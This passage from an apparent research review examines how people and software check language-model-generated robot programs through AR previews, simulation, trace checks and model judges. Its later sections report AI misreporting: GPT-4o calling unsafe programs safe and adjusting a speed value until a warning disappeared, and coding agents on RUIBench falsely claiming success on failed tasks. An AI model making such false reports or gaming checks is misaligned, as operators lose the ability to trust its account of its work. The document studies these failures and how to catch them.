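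Macciò and colleagues used video recordings to count accidental collisions between the robot and either the person or the objects. There were significantly fewer with the overlay (p < 0.01), and at least half of the participants had none. Participants also helped the robot more often (p < 0.04), for example by straightening a badly placed tool before the gripper reached it. Without the overlay, the robot sometimes failed to grasp a badly placed object. The overlay didn't shorten the assembly, which Macciò and colleagues attributed to the robot's scripted motions taking the same time in both conditions.

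The helping matters most for this topic because people compared a motion that hadn't happened yet with the real table and saw that the grasp would fail. An operator checking a preview of the cup program would have to do the same, although with more than three seconds to think. Before the headset session, participants placed the pieces and tools themselves, matching each one to its virtual counterpart, while the researchers did this before the other session. Handling every object first may explain some of the participants' extra alertness.

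### Where people look

Overlays also let people see information without looking away from the robot, as they must with a tablet. In a second Boulder experiment, people steered a drone to photograph targets on a wall. They took more accurate pictures and crashed less when the drone's camera view appeared in a headset rather than on a tablet. Szafir blames the crashes on looking back and forth between the screen and the drone. An overlay removes the need to do this, so people should also notice more of their surroundings.

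According to NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes*, people became significantly better at anticipating a robot and spotting hazards when a smartphone drew the robot's goals, routes and safety zones over the real world. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* that many earlier evaluations leave the reason for such gains unclear, because people may have done better simply by having more information about the robot. Their team at Duke University therefore gave both groups the same information in an experiment published in September 2026.

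Thirty people worked with a robot dog in a cluttered room that stood in for a collapsed building. The dog explored and marked tables, and the participants walked to each marked table and did a short word puzzle. For 15 of them, AR glasses showed a red sphere above the dog (visible even through obstacles), arrows on the floor for the next 4.5 metres of its path, a dashed line for the wearer's own route and a small map in the corner. The other 15 saw the dog, its path and their own route on a phone map. Both groups wore the glasses so the researchers could track their eyes.

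Three times during the task, the researchers stopped the dog, blanked the glasses and asked six questions, three about the robot and three about the surroundings. The questions covered three levels of awareness that psychologists distinguish. Perception is knowing what is there, such as where the robot is. Comprehension is knowing what it means, such as whether the robot is getting closer. Projection is knowing what will happen next, such as whether the robot could hit you if you stood still. The questions about the surroundings were about a remote-controlled car that suddenly crossed the participant's path, a table at head height and a person who walked in while looking at a phone.

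The glasses helped with perception of the robot, but the two groups differed significantly on only one of the three perception questions about it. At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was relative to them, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. Qu and colleagues suggest that the question at the second stop was too easy and that people could hear the robot nearby at the third. The glasses didn't improve comprehension or projection, and the groups didn't differ significantly on any of the nine questions about the surroundings.

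The lack of a gain in projection, the level at which an operator judges a preview, does not necessarily contradict the Brown result, because the tasks differed. The Brown participants only had to study one complete motion, which stayed on display until they answered, and they could walk around the table to see it from different sides. The Duke participants were walking through an obstacle course and had to say which part of the room the robot would go to after the 4.5 metres of path on display.

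The eye-tracking data may explain the effect of the surroundings. The table shows the share of fixation time, when the eyes rest on something, spent on each part of the view.

| Share of fixation time on | AR glasses | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| The map (in the glasses or on the phone) | 35.0% | 64.7% |
| Graphics drawn over the room | 28.3% | none shown |
| The real surroundings | 29.8% | 29.4% |

People wearing augmented-reality glasses looked at the map much less than phone users did, as expected from the argument for overlays. But they spent almost all the time they saved looking at the graphics in the room, and looked at the real surroundings no longer than the phone users did. Qu and colleagues had dimmed the graphics and kept them still relative to the floor so that people could follow them from the corner of the eye, but people looked straight at them.

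Qu and colleagues conclude that the speed of saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes between fixations, fully explains the gain in perception from the glasses. People wearing the glasses made faster saccades, and faster saccades went with better knowledge of where the robot was. But saccade speed accounted for only about a third of the effect (an indirect effect of 0.138 out of a total of 0.428). The remaining effect was not statistically significant, but only 28 people had usable eye data, so a real effect of that size could easily fall short of significance.

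An operator checking a preview has an easier job than the Duke participants. The real robot is still, nobody has to walk anywhere, and the operator can replay the motion. The gaze result still matters, because the moving virtual arm attracts the eye, and an operator can notice that a bottle is missing from the scene model only by looking at the real bottle. It would be sensible to replay the motion at least once while watching the objects near the arm and ignoring the gripper. Qu and colleagues recommend sparser graphics, such as signs at key points instead of a continuous path. They also expect people to need to look at the graphics less as they get used to them, but they tested neither idea.

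### Does an overlay make people careless?

An operator who looks in the right places could still approve a motion too easily because the picture is convincing, but the Brown experiment gave no sign of this. People answered faster and more accurately with the headset than with the screen, so they didn't gain speed by checking less. In Genoa, people who saw the motions in advance stepped in to help the robot more often, whereas careless people would have let it fail.

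An operator's feeling of having understood a preview is poor evidence that they have, because confidence can rise without any gain in performance. At Duke, people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were of noticing unexpected changes around them. The glasses group averaged 3.0 and the phone group 2.47. The difference may be chance (p = 0.09), but the glasses group did no better on the questions about the surroundings. At Brown, people using the screen felt less able to predict collisions than they did with no preview, although they judged slightly more motions correctly with it. Neither of those differences was statistically significant.

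The larger gap in the evidence is that the overlays in the Brown, Genoa and Duke experiments showed the robot's real plans, apart from small alignment errors. Participants had no reason to distrust the picture, so these experiments can't show whether people would stop checking it. To find out, researchers would have to include some false overlays, such as one that shows the virtual gripper reaching the cup when the planned motion goes to the jar beside it. They could then count how often participants notice and compare their confidence on false and true overlays.

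Extra trust in a robot is good only if the robot deserves it, though researchers often count it as a benefit. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Tsamis and colleagues in which an overlay of a robot arm's path shortened the task and increased people's trust in the robot. It also mentions a study of automated cars in which passengers saw what the car had detected. This display also revealed what the car had missed, so it could help passengers match their trust to the car's real abilities. A robot preview could do the same by marking the objects in the scene model, so that people notice a bottle the model is missing.

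### How far the results carry over

Pascher and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on how robots can show people what they are about to do. Mobile robots, including drones, appear in 53 of the papers, robotic arms in 13 and humanoids in 11. So most of this research concerns where a whole machine will go. An arm's motion is much more complex than a drone's route, because the arm's elbow can hit something even when the gripper's path is clear.

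The people in 47 of the papers were observers, who watch the robot and step in if needed. The operator's role is similar, except that an operator decides before the robot moves. Nearly all the papers studied one person with one robot. Pascher and colleagues add that researchers often use whichever robot they have and the signals it offers, which limits how far the findings generalise. They also knew of no research that had compared information drawn in its real place with information shown elsewhere, such as text, symbols or a map. The Duke experiment now provides one such comparison, for a walking robot.

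There is therefore little evidence on whether overlays help an operator who approves arm motions. Of the experiments above, only Brown's compared an overlay with a screen for judging whether a planned arm motion is safe, and it used one robot, 14 motions and a headset that is now about ten years old. Newer headsets draw graphics over a larger part of the view, so the advantage may well be larger today, but better screen previews could also have reduced it. I expect the ranking to hold for cluttered tables, where seeing depth matters, and to matter less for a simple cell with one fixed part.

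The participants also never saw any code, so these experiments don't show whether a preview is better or worse than reading the program. Every participant at Brown answered the same yes-or-no question about blocks. None had to notice a motion that avoided every obstacle but went to the wrong object, as an operator of the cup program might need to.

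## Can people tell from a preview that a program will fail?

To judge a whole task from a preview, an operator has to follow the steps, keep track of what the robot is holding and compare the result with the request. Researchers have tested this less thoroughly than judgments of single motions, and most of the experiments used short plans made of named steps, such as "pick up the mug" and "open the fridge", instead of source code.

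### Watching a plan run in a rebuilt scene

The largest test used PerceptTwin, the software that rebuilds a scene from the robot's own map. Gauthier and colleagues asked 93 people to predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. In one condition, people watched a video of the plan running in the rebuilt scene. In the other, they watched a video of the scene's point cloud from several sides, which showed the objects but not the plan running. Both conditions included a picture of the scene. People evidently also knew the names of the plan's steps, because the researchers attribute some wrong answers to how people understand the word "PickUp".

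The researchers asked two types of question. In a consistency question, the plan stops because the robot can't carry out one of the steps. In a logic question, every step runs, and the viewer must judge whether the final scene meets the task's requirements.

| Task | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder a tower of coloured blocks | Logic | The plan runs and succeeds |
| Reorder the tower | Logic | The plan runs but gives the wrong result |
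| Reorder the tower | Consistency | The robot, which has one arm, tries to pick up all the blocks before putting any down |
| Put a tall cone on a dumpster | Consistency | The robot is too short |
| Put a mug in the fridge | Consistency | The robot tries to open the fridge with the mug in its hand |

People predicted both types better with the plan video, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the consistency questions, where accuracy rose by up to 18% on average. Gauthier and colleagues give 8% in a nearly identical abstract on the project's web page, but they give 18% twice in the paper, so the 8% is probably a mistake. It is also unclear whether the 18% is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. If 60% of the answers were right without the plan video, the first would raise accuracy to 78% and the second to about 71%.

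The logic questions matter more to an operator, because a program that finishes but does the wrong thing gives no other warning. But both logic questions were about the same block tower, and only one of them involved a failure. That is too little evidence to conclude that video doesn't help people judge outcomes.

### Failures that the software announces

PerceptTwin's error messages can appear in the video, so Gauthier and colleagues expected a strong effect on the consistency questions. Someone who reads that the robot can't open the fridge because its hand is full doesn't have to work out from the picture that the plan will fail. The gain therefore combines the effects of watching the plan and reading the message. To separate them, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the video without messages, or the messages without the video.

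The fridge plan also shows why a list of steps can mislead. Participants knew that the robot had one arm, but most people could pick up a mug and then open a fridge with the other hand, so the steps look natural in that order. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that people read "PickUp" as something a person does. The language models that wrote plans for the study made similar mistakes, for example when the task was to put a pepper in a cooler, and the researchers suggest that the models learned the pattern from human data. If so, an operator who reads a generated plan may share the assumption that caused the fault. A video of the robot in front of a closed fridge with a mug in its only hand makes the assumption easier to notice.

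To catch failures of logic, the software gives a second language model, the judge, the task and a short text listing what changed in the scene between the start and end of the plan. In the cooler task, the judge rejected a plan because the pepper lay on top of the cooler instead of inside. With up to five rounds of feedback from the simulation and the judge, GPT-5's success rate rose from 24% to 88%, and the smaller GPT-5 Mini's from 8% to 48%.

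Gauthier and colleagues checked the judge's final verdicts by hand and found them accurate, except in one task where it used "unsafe" and "incorrect" interchangeably. During one of the tower tasks, however, the judge twice rejected a plan for not putting the tower inside a box, which nobody had asked for. The person who made the request would have known that the box wasn't required.

PerceptTwin's video shows objects moving but doesn't show changes in the objects themselves. If the robot slices an onion, the onion in the video stays whole, and the slicing appears only in the text record. A viewer who relied on the video alone could conclude that a correct plan had failed.

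### When the finished task looks right

*Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2* (Gad, 2024), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, tested a wider range of faults, but on far fewer people. Four people wore a headset and judged ten previews of one task, in which a small arm puts a blue cube at a marked place and stacks a red cube on it. The virtual arm couldn't move the real cubes, so a coloured virtual slab appeared where each cube would have ended up.

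A text block announced each step, such as "PreGrasp Cube Blue", and wearers could replay any step. They saw a correct run before they started. Three of the ten cases were correct, and the other seven each contained one of these faults:

| Fault | What the wearer could see |
|---|---|
| Reversed order | The text said that the arm was grasping the blue cube, but it took the red one; the blue slab ended up on the red slab |
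| Wrong destination | The text said "Put blue cube in container", but the arm took the blue cube to the red cube's place |
| Early release | The gripper opened before the blue cube reached its goal |
| Gripper stays open | The arm made all its moves, but the cubes stayed where they were |
| Wrong goal position | The arm put the blue cube down away from its goal |
| Wrong pick position | The arm reached for the red cube in a spot where there was no cube |
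| Missing step | The list had no step for grasping the blue cube, and only the red slab appeared |

Participants identified 97% of the failures, and in the same share of cases they also named what had gone wrong. This corresponds to about one mistake. Four people judging seven faulty cases make 28 judgements, so one miss would give 96.4%, while one wrong answer among all 40 judgements would give 97.5%.

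The reversed order was the hardest fault to find. The other six faults left a cube unmoved or in the wrong place, but this one ended with a neat tower, and Gad reports that the robot appeared to have done the task correctly. Participants found the fault only when they replayed the steps and compared them with the text. Some also replayed a correct case to see how it differed.

This worked because the text and the motion disagreed. The planning software had produced the right steps, and Gad had put the fault into the motion. In a preview of a generated program, the labels would usually come from the same code that moves the arm. If the code wrongly picks up the red cube first, the label will show that step too, and the text and the motion will match. The operator can then check the run only against the original request, so the preview should display that request in the operator's own words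 throughout the run.

Two of the faults would look different in practice. Gad made the virtual gripper stay open, but if a real gripper jammed, a preview would still show it closing. A preview can show the gripper staying open only if the program never tells it to close. Similarly, a preview shows an early release if the program opens the gripper too soon, but not if the real cube slips out.

Four participants are too few to show how often other people would miss such faults. If 40% of all operators would overlook a certain fault, there would still be a 13% chance (0.6⁴) that four randomly chosen operators would all find it. The mix of cases may also have helped, because people who meet a fault in seven runs out of ten have much more reason to keep looking than an operator who has approved fifty correct programs in a row.

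The thesis had no comparison group either, so we can't tell how much of the 97% came from the headset, the replay button or the text. Participants said they would probably have missed the failures without the plan and the replays, but Gad didn't test that. A group with only the list of steps would have been an unfair comparison anyway, because the list was wrong in just one of the seven faulty cases and nobody could have found the other six faults by reading it.

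### A preview that people ignore

The only task in Gad's experiment was to watch the preview. When people can choose whether to look, some don't, as Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024) found in *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*. They studied Polaris, a tablet app in which users describe the results they want, such as a cup in the cupboard, and planning software works out the robot's actions. Its Plan Visualizer lists these actions on a timeline over a flat map of the room, and tapping an action shows where everything would be afterwards. It doesn't animate the arm, so users see what the robot will do and where, but not how it will move.

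The team recruited volunteers at the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory and analysed the results of 32, of whom 17 had the visualiser and 15 didn't. Each person had ten minutes to program a robot to help with the washing-up. It had to bring a dirty cup and plate to the person at the counter, wait until both were clean and on the drying rack, and put them in the cupboard. Some people forgot to tell the robot to wait until the dishes were on the rack. The robot then looked for the clean dishes on the counter and stopped when it didn't find them.

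Porfirio and colleagues scored each program from 0 to 4 for how many of the four objectives it could achieve (cleaning each dish and putting each one away). They also counted how many objectives the robot achieved when it ran the program, and how many actions a person would have to take to get the whole job done. Only the number of human actions differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.017), in favour of the visualiser. Eight of the 17 people with the visualiser (47%) wrote programs that scored 3 or 4, compared with 6 of the 15 without it (40%).

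People with the visualiser also rated the app as more useful, the robot as more competent and its behaviour as closer to what they had expected, but these differences could well be chance (p between 0.08 and 0.10). Even the significant result is weak evidence, because the team compared the groups on twelve measures. If the visualiser had no effect, twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.017 or lower almost one time in five. The measures overlap, which reduces that risk somewhat.

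Participants rated their own familiarity with robots on a seven-point scale, and these ratings were related to nearly every measure. Their rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.45 with the program's score, 0.57 with how easy people found the app to use, and −0.40 with workload. Porfirio and colleagues suspect that differences in familiarity hid part of the visualiser's effect. A preview is therefore unlikely to make up for an operator's complete lack of experience with robots.

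How people used the visualiser also varied a lot:

| Use of the visualiser | People | Mean score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked their work or fixed errors with it | 8 | 3.63 |
| Relied on it heavily but couldn't fix their errors | 2 | 0.50 |
| Never opened it, or opened it without scrolling or tapping | 4 | 0.75 |
| Unclear | 3 | 0.66 |

The researchers grouped people after the fact, partly by whether they had managed to fix their errors, so the first group in this table was bound to score well. People who are good at this kind of task may also be more inclined to check their work. The table therefore doesn't prove that the visualiser works for those who use it. The safest finding is that about a quarter of the people who had a preview made no real use of it. Porfirio and colleagues recommend showing such feedback automatically whenever the program changes. An approval screen could also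 start the preview automatically, although the operator might still not pay attention.

The two people who relied on the visualiser without success had to repair their programs. An operator may not need to, because they can reject a faulty program and send it back to the language model. Darboven, Takamido and Ota (2024), in *Enhancing Non-Expert User Interaction with Robots*, looked only at repair. They gave four people without programming experience a simulated arm that ran into trouble while moving a box, for instance because of an obstacle that its motion planner didn't know about. The arm appeared in RViz, a standard 3D viewer for robots. A diagram beside it showed the task's six steps and turned red where something failed, and the software suggested remedies, such as dragging the arm to a different position.

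The four people solved 15 of 16 tasks this way. When they had to fix the same kinds of error in Python code, they solved none and gave up after about 11 minutes, although they could use Google and ChatGPT. The comparison favored the interface, which pointed to the failing step and offered solutions, while the code condition asked beginners to program a robot after a brief explanation. The participants would probably do much better with a current coding agent. Darboven and colleagues tested people on errors that had already occurred and that the software had reported, so the result provides little evidence about whether anyone would have predicted them.

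### Has anyone tested a preview against the code?

There appears to be no published experiment in which one group reads a robot program, another watches a preview of it, and both look for the same planted faults. That comparison would show most directly whether a preview can replace reading the code. Existing studies each cover part of it.

PerceptTwin comes closest to comparing reading with watching, since people in both conditions apparently knew the plan's steps and only one condition showed the steps in action. It can serve as a comparison between reading a text plan and watching it, at least for steps the robot can't carry out. The comparison doesn't extend to reading code, because a list of named steps has no loops, coordinates or step sizes.

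De Pellegrin and Petrick (2024), in *Planning Domain Simulation*, give a good example of why a text plan can be hard to check. Two plans for a warehouse robot contain the same five actions, with two swapped. In the correct plan, the robot picks up a box and then drives to the van. In the faulty one, it drives to the van first and then picks up the box from the neighbouring cell. An animation would presumably make the error obvious, since the box would have to jump to the robot. But they use the example to explain their animation software and report no user tests.

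Software does the judging in other comparisons. Simulated runs by Zhou and colleagues caught a program releasing suction at the wrong height, but a person reading the code might have spotted the error at once. *Robo-Instruct* gives only the researchers' opinion as evidence that people would struggle to spot the error in its toy-collecting program.

Larger experiments have measured people's experience of programming instead. In *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality*, 71 people programmed a real arm, using either the usual handheld controller and written instructions or an AR system that drew extra information around the robot. The researchers then compared the two groups' experience. Knowing whether people enjoy a tool or find it clear is useful, but the Duke experiment showed that people can have a better feeling for the surroundings without giving better answers about them.

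*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that both novices and experts have difficulty detecting errors in code from language models. Plain-language explanations can help people with limited programming skills, especially if they clarify jargon and describe what the code does when it runs. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) reports that explanations from a language model also helped people judge plans more accurately, though they had little effect on trust. Few operators would have to read code without an explanation, so a fair experiment should compare the preview with code that comes with one.

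The outcome of such an experiment could depend on which faults are planted, because a wrong destination is easier to see in a preview and a missing check is easier to find in the code. Researchers should therefore report the results for each kind of fault separately. They would also have to include correct programs, as the Brown experiment included safe motions, to see how often people reject a program that works.

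The experiment would need to be much larger than Gad's. If people find 60% of the faults by reading and 75% by watching, researchers would need about 150 independent judgements of faulty programs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. They would need more if each person judged several programs, because one person's judgements are not fully independent. If familiarity with robots matters as much as it did with Polaris, the groups should include both novices and experienced robot programmers, since the better form of review may differ between them.

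## What do operators miss when they simulate a generated program, and do automatic checks help?

Operators with a simulator usually run the program, change the request and run it again until the result looks right, rather than judging the program from a single run. In 2026, two experiments from the University of Wisconsin–Madison followed people through this cycle. Unlike Gad, the researchers planted no faults, so neither experiment directly measures what people overlook. But both show how people use a simulator, and one also shows what problems remain in a program when they have finished.

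### More runs without better results

Schroder and colleagues gave each of their 35 participants one of three kitchen tasks: setting a table, pouring two cups into a bowl, or clearing the table into a box. Each person did the task three times, using a different version of the interface each time, with up to ten minutes per try. Because all three versions had the physics dry-run, the experiment can't show whether previewing helps, only what people gain when they can also see and edit the plan.

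In the simplest version, participants typed a request and watched the simulation without seeing the plan. A second version listed the plan's main steps, with the arm and object for each. The full version also let participants open each step, replay the simulation one step at a time and change numbers such as the cup's final position.

Participants felt more in control with the full version than with the plainest one (3.50 against 3.15 on a five-point scale, p = 0.007) and found the robot's behaviour clearer (4.77 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale, p = 0.026). The version with a read-only list of steps didn't differ significantly from either of the others on these measures. Participants also rated their workload higher with the full version than with the read-only list (38 against 30 out of 100, p = 0.002). Most of the extra workload came from clearing the table, the easiest task, where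 the additional controls helped little.

People also ran the simulator more often with the full version, averaging 7.6 runs per task, compared with 4.7 for the plainest version and 4.3 for the read-only list. But task success, scored from 0 to 3 by how many parts of the task came out right, did not differ significantly between the versions. Someone who can move a cup's target by 2 cm will tend to run the simulation again to see the effect, so the extra runs probably reflect extra adjustments rather than closer inspection. The number of runs is therefore a poor sign of how carefully an operator has checked a program. Task success rose with practice from the first try to the third (r = 0.34).

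Schroder and colleagues scored outcomes but didn't count the plans that looked right in simulation and then failed on the real arms, so the study doesn't show how many faulty plans people missed.

Participants could see some failures but couldn't make sense of them. Six people noticed that similar requests led to different plans, and one couldn't understand why a request had worked on the first try and failed on the next two. The language model had sometimes put the steps in a different order, which left the arm in an awkward joint configuration from which it could not reach the next position. The simulation showed the arm falling short but not why. An operator who approves one plan for "clear the table" therefore has little assurance about the next plan the model writes for the same words.

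*Alchemist* (Karli, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined a chat window, a terminal and a 3D view of the robot in one interface. A code editor stayed hidden until the user pressed a button, so that the code wouldn't overwhelm beginners. Five researchers from biology, chemistry and biophysics and five robotics students used the system to program an arm for a mock laboratory task, pouring beads from measuring cylinders into a beaker. Some participants who had trouble placing objects kept rewording their request, although changing a number would have been quicker. Users of an earlier system had shown the same reluctance to deal with details.

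Only one of the five life scientists opened the editor. When something went wrong, the scientists described the problem to the language model GPT-4, and one said they lacked the confidence to examine the code. Four of the five robotics students edited the code themselves. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern suggests that giving novices both code and a preview won't make them check both. Reading the code might not have helped much, because Karli and colleagues traced the main failures to motion planning and the camera system, which went wrong independently of the generated code. One scientist, whose robot arm kept knocking things over, rated the system's usability at 12.5 out of 100.

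### Five checks on the recorded motion

People are bad at judging some things by eye, such as whether a gripper moves at 0.9 or 1.1 metres per second, but software can calculate them from the execution trace. Kim and colleagues wrote five checks that do this, which users can switch on before a run. Each check returns "OK", a warning or an error, with a plain-language explanation. The last column of this table gives an example of what each check would miss, inferred from how the checks work.

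| Check | What the software calculates | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The distance between a box around the gripper and a box around each object; an overlap is an error | The elbow hits the shelf |
| Joint speed | How fast a reference point on each link moves, in metres per second | The wrist spins quickly on the spot |
| Gripper pose | Whether the gripper moves fast in the direction its fingers point, which could spear someone | The gripper swings sideways into someone |
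| Pinch points | The gaps between the arm's own links, where a hand could get caught | The arm traps a hand against the table |
| Space used | The volume of the smallest convex shape around all the arm's positions; more than half of the permitted workspace brings a warning | The arm makes a small motion exactly where somebody is standing |

The speed check's name is misleading because it uses how fast the links travel through space in place of how fast the joints turn. A wrist that turns once per second moves a point 5 cm from its axis at 2π × 0.05 = 0.31 metres per second, well below the recommended limit of 1 metre per second. A motor could therefore turn too fast without causing a warning.

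The collision check can also raise false alarms. It encloses each object in a box whose sides run parallel to the axes of the workspace, whichever way the object lies. A 20 cm spoon lying diagonally gets a box of about 14 by 14 cm, most of it empty, and the check counts a collision if the gripper enters an empty corner. Picking up an object also brings the fingers right up to it, so a check like this needs to account for which object the robot is supposed to touch.

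When a check finds a problem, the user can press a "fix" button, which sends the warning to the language model, GPT-4o. The model rewrites the program, and the user can read the new version and run it again.

To test the checks, Kim and colleagues divided 18 people aged 19 to 68 into two groups. Both groups had the chat window and the simulated run, a playback of the robot's motion, and one group also had the checks. Everyone programmed a small robot arm to throw objects away, sort apples by ripeness and prepare breakfast, with ten minutes for each task. The researchers gave each final program 2 points for every check it passed, 1 for a warning and 0 for an error, for a maximum of 10.

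| Task | With checks | Simulation only | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 0.026 |
| Sorting apples | 6.67 | 5.44 | 0.027 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 0.22 |

The checks improved the scores in the two easier tasks by about 1.2 points, roughly the difference between an error and a warning on one check. But the scores came from the same five checks, and one group could see which checks their program failed and press a button to address the failures, so their higher scores are unsurprising. The score also doesn't measure whether the robot did its job, so an arm that barely moved would get close to 10. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the checks' results with the opinions of robotics experts, and a problem with the real gripper prevented participants from seeing the tasks carried out in full.

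The scores of the group without checks better show what operators miss. They could replay the simulated run as often as they liked, but their programs still scored between 3.9 and 5.6 on average. A program that scores 5 has a warning or an error on at least three of the five checks. So people who had only the simulation left many issues in their programs that software could find in the trace. It's less clear how much these issues mattered. Some participants may have run out of time, and others may have seen a fast motion and not minded. One participant ignored the speed warnings because they assumed the robot would stand behind a barrier. That is reasonable if there is a barrier, and the software has no information about one.

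Some participants used the button without checking what it did. One said, "I didn't really analyze it", and described pressing the buttons again if the first fix hadn't worked. Another postponed the checks until the robot could do the task, and treated them as fine-tuning. Participants also complained that some fixes were too cautious. One wanted the arm to pass above an object, but the rewritten program avoided it so cautiously that the arm got stuck.

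These habits matter for approval because every fix creates a new program. An operator who watches a run, sees a speed warning, presses "fix" and then approves has approved a program they haven't seen run. The interface could prevent this by disabling the approval button until the new version has run in the simulator.

### Why rules in the prompt are not enough

A simpler approach would be to give the language model the safety rules and let it check its own program. Kim and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on the same three tasks. In one condition, the prompt contained the rules and told the model to revise any code that might break them. In the other, the model received the results of the five trace checks after each run. It had up to five attempts per task and could stop early by reporting that the program was complete.

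With the rules in its prompt, the model stopped after two or three attempts and often described its programs as safe when the trace contained collisions, high speeds or a badly turned gripper. In one case, it wrote that it had reduced the speed "to enhance safety", but the motion was still unsafe. These programs scored 6.3 on average. When the model revised its programs with the trace checks, it used all five attempts every time, and the average was 7.7. Both methods scored 8 on the sorting task.

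This was a small test of a model more than two years old, and again the checks that guided one condition also scored the results. A current model would surely write better programs. But if it had only the program, it would still have to infer the arm's route, which the trace records.

Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that the model can repair it. Neither condition got rid of the pinch points, which Kim and colleagues attribute partly to the small set of primitives and to the arm's starting pose. They also noticed that the model kept changing the number in `reduce_speed` until a speed warning disappeared, instead of trying a different motion. An operator may therefore have to decide whether a program is acceptable despite a warning that nobody can remove.

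### Faults that appear only when the program runs

The checks in *RoboCritics* examine how the arm moves. Zhou and colleagues, whose system writes programs for ABB's industrial robots, also examined what happened to the objects. Their software checks each program in three stages. It first checks that the program is complete, with matching brackets and no placeholders. It then reviews whether the program uses the tools, signals and motions the user requested. Finally, it runs the program in RobotStudio on a virtual version of the robot's controller.

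The checks on the text were useful. When a language model wrote five programs without manuals or examples, all five had the right structure, but only one passed the content review. The others contained mistakes such as instructions that don't exist in ABB's language. Of ten programs written later with manuals and examples, the review flagged four for faults including missing tools and excessive speed.

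Simulating a suction gripper then revealed a fault that neither text check had clearly identified. The robot was to move boxes from a conveyor to a pallet, and the program told the suction cup to let go 40 mm above the top of a box 100 mm high. The program kept the same release height for the next boxes, which were 200 mm high, so the cup was 60 mm below the top of the box. The correct release height was 100 mm higher. The code was valid and the arm could reach every position, but in the simulation the box failed to come loose when the suction switched off, because the cup was inside it. A real suction cup can't enter a box, so a real arm would presumably have pressed the box into the pallet.

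An operator watching the simulated run could have spotted this fault, but the software found it without a picture. After the suction switched off, the software read the box's position from the simulator. It accepted the placement only if the box had stopped moving with the tool and lay close to its target. This kind of check tests whether the robot did the job, which *RoboCritics* does not. Someone must first define the right outcome, which is easier for a box on a pallet than for a neatly set table.

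A fault in another program, which had to stack 14 of the taller boxes in a pyramid, would have been easy to miss. The first two versions failed because the arm couldn't reach some of the positions. The third placed six boxes correctly before the controller stopped it because one of the wrist joints had gone out of range. After each box, the program returned the arm to a stored home pose in which that joint was already turned to about 112 degrees, and a later move turned it past its limit. The language model fixed this by changing the program to first move the arm to a pose with the joint near zero and then let the controller choose how to get home.

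An operator who watched the first six boxes and assumed the other eight would go the same way would have approved a faulty program. People are likely to do this with repetitive tasks because watching every cycle is tedious. Software can run all the cycles at high speed and report the first one that fails. If the operator needs to watch only one cycle, it should be the one that differs most from the others.

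Zhou and colleagues describe their results as case evidence from one simulated cell. The cases show that such faults exist but not how common they are.

Professional robot programmers also seem to rely on seeing the motion. Li and colleagues' survey describes a case study at a company that programs ABB robots, where four engineers tried a coding agent. They finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it, and they missed the visual feedback they normally get from the virtual robot.

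### Comparing a run with one known to be right

If a correct program for a task already exists, software can compare its run with the generated program's run. Van der Vleuten, Mathur and colleagues (2025) did this in *EnvTrace* for a synchrotron beamline, a laboratory station where intense X-rays strike a sample. Programs there move the sample with motors, set its temperature and trigger a detector. The researchers ran each generated program and a reference program in a simulated copy of the control system, which tracks positions and settings but doesn't simulate the full physics.

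The software records every change as a name, a value and a time. It then lines up the two records and scores how well they match, from 0 to 1. For programs that don't involve temperature, the score is

score = 0.8 × (share of changes that match) + 0.2 × (timing score)

Comparing runs is more reliable than comparing program text, because a small change in the text can have a large effect: one character can send a motor to +10 instead of −10. In one test, the task was to scan a sample on a grid from 0 to 0.3 mm across and 0 to 0.6 mm down. The reference program used `xabs(x)`, which moves the sample to position x. The program written by the open model Athene-v2 differed only in using `xr(x)`, which moves the sample by a distance of x, and in making the same change for y. The distances add up, so the sample finishes 1.8 mm across and 3.6 mm down instead of 0.3 and 0.6. A reader could easily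 overlook those few letters, but the trace clearly shows the sample leaving the grid.

The faulty scan was badly wrong and scored 0.53, but a correct program by GPT-5 scored only 0.65. The GPT-5 program measured the right points in a different order from the reference, because it followed a zigzag path to save motor movement. Van der Vleuten and colleagues stress that a low score may mean a different reading of the request and not an error. On the harder requests, programs by experienced beamline scientists scored about the same as those by the best models.

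An operator who approves a new program usually has no reference to compare it with. When the program revises one they have already approved, the software could run both versions, compare their traces and highlight the differences, which could solve the problem with the "fix" button. For the cup program, the display might show that the arm now lifts the cup 5 cm higher and otherwise moves as before. Nobody appears to have tested such a display with operators.

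### Can an AI model watch the run instead?

Trace checks work for requirements that somebody has expressed as numbers. Checking whether a table looks properly set would require something closer to human judgement, and AI models that can interpret images are the obvious candidates.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on which model does the judging. The benchmark tested two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, on 30 simulated tasks ranging from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to inserting a graphics card. The agents could see the scene only through cameras and had to decide for themselves when they had finished. Separate software then used the simulator's records to determine whether they had succeeded.

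Claude Code reported success on 82% of the tasks it failed, and Codex did so on 71%. Overall, 26% of Claude Code's success claims and 22% of Codex's were false.

The agents often already had the evidence that their claims were false. Bai and colleagues gave the last camera images the agents had received to a model instance that had not taken part in the task. It recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model that had made the false claims. The agents made most of their false claims without looking again (70% for Claude Code and 92% for Codex).

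This is a good reason for operators not to rely on the agent that wrote the program when it reports that the simulated run went well. A fresh model that sees only the request and the final images is a better judge, but it would still have missed between a fifth and a third of these failures. The figures also don't measure how often it would reject a successful run.

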